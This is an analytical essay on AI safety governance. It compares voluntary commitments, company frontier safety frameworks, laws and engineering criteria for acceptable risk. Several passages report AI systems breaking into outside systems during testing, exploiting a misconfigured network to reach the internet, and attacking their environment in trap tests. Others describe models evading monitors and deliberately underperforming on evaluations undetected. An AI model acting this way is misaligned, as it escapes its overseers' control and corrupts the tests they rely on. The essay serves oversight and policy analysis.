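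The provisions on outside checks are weaker than those on thresholds. Companies should consider the results of independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate", and take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks and compliance, so a company could apparently meet this requirement by saying that it involves nobody. Companies may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should share those details with their home government or another trusted body, as appropriate.

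A company may also change its approach if it publishes the change and its reasons. On a natural reading, this lets a company raise one of its own thresholds after finding that a new model would cross the old one. The text contains no penalty for breaking a commitment. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who welcomed the agreement, said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

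### The White House accord: four layers of control

Five of the six companies in the 2026 accord had also made the Seoul commitments, so they have promised both to set thresholds and to build the accord's four layers. The sixth, Nvidia, was not among the original 16 Seoul signatories.

The layers, in the order in which The Tribune quotes them, are:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from breaking into computer systems.
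2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator that independently assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord is therefore more definite than Seoul about who checks. It requires every company to use an outside auditor, without Seoul's qualifier "if at all". But the internal team and the auditor both check whether the controls are "operating as intended". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a similar phrase from the accord's opening, where the companies say their controls should ensure that the technology "behaves as intended".

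The company decides what its safeguards are intended to do. Suppose it designs a filter to catch nine out of ten requests for help with chemical weapons. If an auditor tests the filter and finds that it does, the auditor can correctly report that it is operating as intended. A board committee might ask whether missing one in ten is acceptable, but none of the four layers requires anyone to answer that question.

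The accord requires a company to fix any problem it finds, but does not specify what happens if the company cannot. Under the Seoul commitments, the company would then have to give up the model.

The original accord set no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on 3 December 2026, when they met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. The companies could use these standards to state how much risk they accept, but the commitment does not require it.

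Two of the new promises leave room for delay. According to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors must be in place by a fixed date but have no deadline for finishing their work.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government had not announced a way to enforce it. After the December meeting, LaCasse described the new deadlines as binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but added that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Stan calls the pledges voluntary, which seems more accurate. The signatories wrote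 that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

### A sentence from each, against the five blanks

To make the comparison with Seoul fair, the table below uses one of the accord's more specific sentences, which sets out the first layer of controls, rather than only its promise to develop technology "safely". In the Seoul sentence, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds.

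| Specification | The Seoul sentence | The accord's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms | Open | Partly filled: it names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples |
| To whom | Open | Open |
| How much risk | Partly filled: there must be a limit, but the sentence does not supply it | Open for biological and chemical threats; disputable for hacking |
| Who judges | Open | Open |
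| On what evidence | Open | Partly filled: monitoring during training and deployment |

Other parts of each document supply some of the missing details. Another clause in the Seoul text makes the company the judge of whether residual risk is below its threshold. The accord's third layer adds an auditor's assessment to the evidence. Neither text specifies whom the company must protect or gives a probability.

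Under the accord, companies must have controls to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Read literally, this allows no intrusions, so one repeat of the 2026 testing incidents would be a breach. That would make it the strictest limit in either text. The wording could also describe the purpose of the controls, in which case a company with serious controls has complied even if a model gets past them. The second reading fits the rest of the document better, because the companies also promise to find and fix problems, so they evidently expect to have some.

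Both texts leave most of their gaps for the companies to fill. Under the Seoul commitments, each company does this in its safety framework, with advice from governments where the company considers it appropriate. Under the accord, each company does it in its internal standards, and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards and best practices. Congress could eventually fill the accord's gaps itself if it turned the accord into law.

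Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for a similar division of labour earlier the same month. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that, at the King's meeting with AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland, he opposed a coordinated pause and said that each company was responsible for safe deployment. A few days later he told an interviewer that if laboratories could not make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down". He did not specify how anyone would establish that laboratories could not make their models safe.

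### The Dumfries House Principles

That September meeting also led to the Dumfries House Principles. Participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon worked on them in confidential discussions with people from government, universities and charities. King Charles III then held a reception at Buckingham Palace for their launch.

Reports conflict over whether the companies signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls them signatories. Freedom Bunker reports that none has formally signed, and that royal sources treat the companies' attendance and help with the drafting as a sign of voluntary support. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement fits the second account better. It lists the companies as participants and quotes an OpenAI executive, George Osborne, who "welcomes" the principles but doesn't say that OpenAI has adopted them.

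Many of the headings would be hard to disagree with. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten, including "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design". The second means that developers should build safety in from the start, but it doesn't specify how much safety is enough. The Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported that the drafters also want developers to address "potential existential risks".

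The explanatory text under the headings is more specific. It says people should be able to appeal to a human being when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. Humans must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty, and merely signing off a machine's decision does not count. The text also singles out children and vulnerable adults as needing protection from manipulation, which goes further towards answering "to whom" than the accord's first-layer sentence or the Seoul thresholds.

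These rules cover who decides and whom to protect, and a company could follow or break them without anyone estimating a risk. The principles say that red lines for the most serious dangers, which are biological weapons, AI that copies itself without human direction, and attacks on critical systems, should require international agreement. They do not say where those lines are until governments reach one.

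The Ditchley Foundation hopes that people will use the principles to judge their choices, and states that its aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system". The principles do not require companies to report anything, and Thesis9 notes that no body checks whether companies comply.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

Burnham wants governments to make an international agreement of that kind. Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, and he hopes the group's leaders will agree the compact at their summit in Manchester. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the summit dates as 27 and 28 November.

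The proposal has four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should have reason to be confident that AI does good, for example in medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

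Burnham groups all this under one principle, that humans must "always retain control over AI systems". The word "always" rules out any tolerable failure rate, but the principle comes from a press release and is not yet a standard that anyone could apply. The first guardrail also does not specify whose wishes count, though the fourth suggests that obeying whoever is using the system would not be enough.

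Unlike the other three texts, the proposal would make governments parties to the agreement, so companies would not be making promises only about themselves. Burnham has not said who the independent experts would be, whether they could stop a release, or what a country or company would face for breaking the terms. He already has a prominent opponent in Trump, whose country belongs to the G20. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

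The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, will make the first attempt to fill in the details. It is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It cannot assume that existing methods work. The institute warned in a letter, which Burnham cited to the committee, that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that it knows of no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

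## The practices that the word is taken to require

Any new British standards can build on existing practices. In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed nine, starting with a system of thresholds at which a company would add safeguards or be ready to pause. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025. It found that all twelve promised safeguards on release and some form of accountability, and that nine set capability thresholds.

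Some of these practices make a model less dangerous, such as training it to refuse requests for help with weapons. Others, such as testing, measure the danger and lower the risk only if a bad result changes what the company does.

### Finding the dangers and testing for them

A company starts by developing threat models, which describe how particular abilities of its AI model could contribute to severe harm. For example, a model that gives good laboratory advice could help someone make a biological weapon at home. This step is meant to reduce the chance that the company overlooks a danger and never tests for it.

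OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new since 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Requiring measurability is practical but slightly odd, because a danger can be just as serious when nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI keeps a second list of dangers that need more research, including models that deliberately do badly on tests.

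The next practice is testing models for dangerous capabilities. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment describes the ideal experiment for finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers would give capable beginners a laboratory and the model, tell them to build and release a weapon, and see whether they did better than a group without the model. Nobody could run that experiment, so evaluators use substitutes. They can have beginners work with a harmless microbe that poses similar difficulties or, much more cheaply, check whether the model can answer an expert's questions. The cheaper tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is unlikely to be able to guide an actual attacker, but passing them doesn't show that it could.

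OpenAI first runs automated tests, with a score set in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. It can then ask experts to investigate. Its evaluators use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, because an attacker would try to obtain the same. METR quotes OpenAI's finding that models like deep research, before safeguards, were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats.

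### If a model can do X, then Y must be in place

Companies usually tie tests to action through what Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls an if-then commitment. If a model has ability X, the company must have mitigations Y in place, and it will delay the model if they are not ready. X is a capability threshold, or "tripwire".

In his example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model can do this may release it only in ways that reliably keep a determined attacker from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model so that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

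A commitment to add safeguards if models become dangerous suits people who disagree about whether or when that will happen. Someone who expects dangerous models next year gets a promise of safeguards next year, and someone who thinks they will never arrive agrees to little more than the cost of testing. Developers also avoid expensive precautions for harmless models.

But both halves have to be definite. A tripwire works only if tests detect it in time, so Karnofsky suggests that the company leave a buffer and act when a model seems to be getting close. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" for this purpose. The second half is harder to define, because "reliably fail" could mean that one attacker in 100 succeeds or one in a million.

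### Safeguards, security and monitoring

Safeguards against misuse are meant to stop people from using a released model to do harm. Developers train the model to refuse, add classifiers (programs that scan its activity for signs of misuse), suspend accounts, and reserve some abilities for people they trust. Tests of these measures usually produce a success rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports that Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads, up from 96.23 per cent for the previous model. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 such attempts could still expect about two to work.

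Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can bypass all of these safeguards by running the model privately and training away its refusals. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each critical threshold, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends "level 2+" for models that could greatly help with weapons or cyberattacks. This level is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals, and may include background checks and round-the-clock searches for intruders. It recommends level 4 for a model that could replace any team of Google's AI researchers at similar cost. Google's security staff test the defences by trying to break in. The company warns that its recommendations will have little effect unless the whole industry follows them, since a thief can target whichever developer has the weakest security.

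Monitoring is meant to catch whatever gets past the other measures. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new classifiers check every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes, and are designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. They add about 20 per cent to the computing power required.

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a company monitors only the models it considers dangerous, a test that underestimates a model's capabilities also leaves that model without the monitoring that might have revealed the mistake. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all models above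 a certain capability during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks for rewards.

### Incident reports, outside checks and the power to stop

Incident reporting means telling governments, the public or other developers what happened when something goes wrong. It cannot undo the harm but may prevent a repeat. Companies have mostly chosen which incidents to report and when. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges there were 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at the company.

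Outside evaluation should reduce the risk that a company misses or plays down a problem with its own model. The value of the resulting report depends heavily on how much time and access the evaluator had. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the nonprofit SecureBio describes checking Astra's biological abilities. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days, but it got four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

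OpenAI has since offered better terms to four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi quotes Apollo's conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Zvi welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution objected more broadly that such audits are "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled"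 until the companies settle and publish the details.

Board oversight is meant to protect safety decisions from commercial pressure. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends whether to release a model. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. This process leaves a record of who knew what, which is valuable if something goes wrong, but the people running the business still choose whether to release the model.

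The last practice is stopping development or release, which limits the risk while safeguards are missing or broken. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. OpenAI has used such halts several times. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training exploited a misconfigured network on 20 September 2026 and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI has also built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

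These costly pauses are good evidence that the practices can change what a company does. They don't show that a company pauses often enough, because outsiders rarely learn of the times it considered pausing and carried on.

### One threshold from test to release

OpenAI's handling of the first Astra model involved nearly all of these practices. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

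On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold. Earlier models had reached only the lower threshold, "High". OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for the final decision to place Astra at the Critical level, which OpenAI announced on 1 September. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously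 unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through the defences of both.

The safeguards had to deal with both malicious users and models that launch attacks on their own initiative. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick models into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI also used the Hugging Face breach to design a trap that gave a model a very hard task and the chance to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving it. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

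OpenAI at first restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, Sol, to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and that it can sometimes evade the monitors when researchers tell it to. OpenAI points out that Astra breaks safety rules less often overall. That is somewhat reassuring, but weaker monitoring makes the remaining violations harder to find.

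Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt is debatable. It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold until 28 August, but it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. The wording gives OpenAI a defence, because it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate standards, and the company declared Astra Critical and the safeguards sufficient in the same post. But a company that writes the standard and decides when its model has met it can end a halt whenever it likes.

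The bigger problem is that OpenAI worked out much of its Critical standard with a finished model already waiting, although a criterion is supposed to come before the decision it governs. In 2025, OpenAI left the standard unwritten and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, when it already suspected that Astra had crossed the threshold.

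### Where Google DeepMind's framework differs

OpenAI was still applying the second version of its framework, from 2025, when it released Astra. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework dates from 17 April 2026.

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Similar, plus nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation, and models that could undermine human control |
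| Levels | High and Critical | Tracked (significant harm) and Critical (severe harm) |
| Before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | Safeguards that reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable level" |
| During development | Safeguards at Critical, or a halt | Security for the weights; no safeguards against misuse required |
| If a rival's model has weaker safeguards | May relax its own only if overall risk does not meaningfully rise, it says so publicly, and it stays stricter than the rival | One factor in judging whether the risk is acceptable |
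| Who decides | Company leaders, with an advisory group and a board committee | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |

The row on development matters because the Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing. OpenAI believes the safeguards it was then using on released models would have prevented the breach, which is a strong argument for applying them before release. Google DeepMind's rules are a little stricter than the table shows, since they require safeguards for "high-risk" internal use when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour.

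Google DeepMind is more open about relying on judgement, saying that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It wants mitigations to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". It therefore matters who does the balancing, but the governance section is a single paragraph that names no committee. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary in the newsletter Frontier Risk, calls the section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

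OpenAI has proposed replacing some of these private thresholds with shared ones. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. The level would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. Pachocki concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories. They are also a less direct measure of a model's capacity for harm than a hacking test, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

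### Which practices the law requires

Most risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the *International AI Safety Report*, but a few governments had started to make practices legal requirements. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that refuse must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

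The Code's safety and security chapter comes close to requiring a stated risk tolerance. Signatories must set criteria for when a systemic risk is acceptable and judge their models by them. According to the passage METR quotes, a company must define measurable tiers for each risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It "may additionally" use estimates of risk to define them. As under the Seoul commitments, a company could therefore meet the requirement with a limit on abilities alone, such as that the model cannot attack a well-protected network unaided.

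California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers their thresholds for catastrophic risk. If a developer violates its own framework, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million in court. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in immediate danger.

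In California, publishing a promise can make it enforceable. But this gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is hard to violate.

Developers may also separate their legal promises from their other ones. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for the Californian law and the EU Code. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and can include practices that go beyond legal requirements. To enforce the promise to halt development at the Critical level, California might first have to show that the promise is part of the framework the law covers.

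New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will then have 72 hours to report a safety incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These laws are weakest on independent checking. According to NPR, no law required companies to use outside evaluators as of September 2026, and the EU only recommends doing so.

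### What testing cannot show

Nearly all of these duties and promises depend on tests, and the people who run the tests acknowledge their limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure the results apply much beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, thinks that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems become more complex. A group of agents working together has many more sources of variation than a single model answering questions.

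Tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot. Astra exploited two unknown flaws, which proves that it can exploit such flaws. If it had found none, the evaluators might have used the wrong prompts or tools. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any one-time test as a lower limit on what a model can do.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common and could let dangerous abilities go undetected. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they think nobody is watching. In experiments that pushed Astra to evade the monitors, OpenAI found that it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected.

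Testing also has a statistical limit. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, or 30,000 failures in a million tasks. Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

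Tests are still worth running. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat on a task, they are not pursuing some long-term goal beyond it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about safety. He is probably right, but that evidence can be too weak to support the decisions based on it.

### How much risk is left

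A company can identify dangers, test for them, add safeguards after crossing a threshold, bring in evaluators, brief the board and pause when something breaks, all without saying how much risk remains. It will then have a refusal rate, a security level and an alert time, but none of these is a level of risk. Working out the risk would take further estimates, including how much damage a successful attack would do, as it would with the capability thresholds that the Seoul commitments allow.

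The frameworks do not require that step. OpenAI's staff must assess the residual risk before a Critical model is released, but they do not have to estimate its probability, and the framework does not define "sufficiently minimize" numerically. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made this objection when the current version came out in 2025, arguing that it "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards state no level of assurance. Google DeepMind does not give a number for its "acceptable level" either.

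That criticism goes slightly too far, since the framework did lead OpenAI to delay Astra and strengthen its safeguards. But people outside the company cannot tell whether the delay was long enough. When OpenAI announced Astra, it reported a refusal rate to one decimal place but gave no estimate of the chance that the model would contribute to a disaster large enough to count as severe under its framework.

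## Judging acceptability without numbers

OpenAI could have had good grounds for judging Astra's risk acceptable even without a probability. Engineers and regulators decided which risks to accept long before they could calculate them, and they still use criteria based on something easier to judge than the size of the risk. They may ask whether the developer could reasonably have done more, whether the new system is worse than the old one, how much danger it adds, or whether the developer can argue convincingly that it is safe. These criteria can give different answers about the same system.

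### As low as reasonably practicable

British employers generally have a legal duty to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", to a level engineers call "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), began when an unsupported roadway in a mine collapsed and killed a miner. Lord Justice Asquith explained that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave the risk in place only if that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. The owner must therefore install a prop even if it costs slightly more than the injuries it is likely to prevent.

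OpenAI's newer monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power its models need. Under ALARP, a developer without similar monitoring would have to show that the expense of adding it was grossly out of proportion to the danger. Arguing that its models were already fairly safe would not be enough, because ALARP requires cheap precautions even when the risk is small.

But ALARP permits whatever danger remains after all reasonable precautions, however great. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, a developer who has taken every reasonable precaution meets the standard but may still cause a catastrophe. British safety regulators guard against this by also setting a limit on the yearly probability of death, above which they would not normally allow an activity.

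ALARP also depends on estimates more than it seems to, since nobody can call a safety measure's cost disproportionate without some idea of how much it would reduce the risk. For familiar hazards, inspectors can mostly avoid the calculation by asking whether an employer follows established good practice, but AI developers have had only a few years to establish any.

### At least as good as what exists

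French railway engineers use a criterion called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes it as one way to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

Because GAMAB applies to risk "overall", designers may increase any individual risk as long as the total does not rise. Suppose that an old metro line injures eight passengers a year at its doors and two in collisions, while a planned driverless line would injure three at the doors and five in collisions. The new line passes because total injuries would fall from ten a year to eight, even though injuries from collisions would more than double.

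A metro authority can count past injuries, and passengers have lived with the old line for years, which is some evidence that they accept its risk. An AI developer's nearest equivalent is last year's model. Its record covers a few months, its worst failures may be too rare to have happened yet, and nobody has established that the public accepts its risk. Harm also grows with use, so a new model that is as dangerous per task as the old one but does ten times as many tasks will do about ten times as much harm.

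### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to a chosen baseline, whereas absolute risk is the whole risk it poses. Marginal risk can depend heavily on which baseline is chosen. Suppose that an amateur trying to make a poison has a 1 per cent chance of success with a search engine, 2.9 per cent with the best model on the market and 3 per cent with a new model. The new model's developer could truthfully report that it adds 2 percentage points of risk compared with a world without AI, or 0.1 points compared with a world that already has the existing models.

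The smaller figure matters because withholding a model can prevent only the harm that would not have happened anyway. If a rival has published the weights of an equally capable model, nobody can recall them. A second developer that refuses to answer the same questions will then stop few poisoners, and it will inconvenience honest chemists. This is part of the reasoning behind OpenAI's framework, which lets the company relax some safeguards if a rival has released a similar model without them.

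The trouble is that each release can become part of the baseline for the next. Jide Alaga and Michael Chen raised this worry about shifting baselines in a 2025 paper on marginal risk. Suppose that a rule allows every new model to add up to 10 per cent to the risk of the last one:

risk after n releases = starting risk × 1.1ⁿ

If a rule lets each release raise the risk by 10% over the newest models on the market, the risk can more than double after eight releases (1.1⁸ is 2.14) and roughly triple after twelve (1.1¹² is 3.14) without any release breaking the rule. Six companies that each release two models a year would reach twelve releases in a year. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline at, say, the models available in January 2026, so that the twelfth release could take the total risk no higher than the first could. But a fixed baseline would gradually stop reflecting what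 criminals can already get elsewhere, which was the reason for looking at marginal risk.

Every company's assessment of marginal risk can also leave out a danger, even one that isn't growing. Suppose that five companies sell equally capable models, which together create a 1 per cent chance each year of a mass poisoning. If one company withdrew its model, the poisoners would use another, so the chance would stay close to 1 per cent. Each company can correctly say that its model adds almost no risk. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide for a company that can control only its own model, but a poor one for a government that could regulate all five.

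### A strong argument for safety

A safety case, the structured argument that Habli recommends, puts the burden of proof on the developer. The method spread in Britain after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to rules that bar an offshore installation from operating until the regulator accepts its operator's safety case.

Requiring a safety case forbids a developer from going ahead merely because nobody has proved that a system is dangerous. It suits new technologies, since the developer can use whatever evidence fits the system and doesn't need an older equivalent. But it permits anything the reviewer finds convincing, so a weak or friendly reviewer makes it worthless. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that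 the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe.

| Criterion | What it permits | What it forbids | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALARP | Any risk left after all proportionate precautions | Omitting a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate | Has no upper limit of its own |
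| GAMAB | A new danger, if the total risk is no higher | An overall step backwards | Needs an equivalent system with a known and accepted record |
| Marginal risk | A dangerous system, if the baseline is nearly as dangerous | A large addition to the baseline | The baseline can rise with every release |
| Safety case | Any system whose developer convinces the reviewer | Going ahead because nobody has proved danger | Depends on the reviewer and on how strong "strong" is |

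### Anthropic's change of standard

Anthropic has publicly changed the kind of criterion it uses to judge acceptable risk. It first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the policy in force before February 2026 committed the company to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels, whether or not other developers did the same. The policy defined "acceptable" without a number, through "AI Safety Levels", which were sets of safeguards that a model needed once its abilities passed a threshold. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to specify them later.

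Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise on 24 February 2026. Its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), covers what had worked under the earlier policy and then what had not. Among the successes, Anthropic said that the need to meet level 3 had pushed it to develop better classifiers for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it had put the full set of safeguards in place in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the original policy.

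Anthropic found the thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Once its models could pass most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but those results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking governments and rivals to act. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth.

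The higher levels might also have been impossible for one company to reach alone. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that the strictest grade of security for model weights, meant to stop the world's most capable intelligence agencies, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have formally kept its promise by writing easy requirements for levels 4 and 5, but it says it rejected that option because doing so would have defeated the policy's purpose.

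Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If one of them pauses to add safeguards while the rest carry on without any, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

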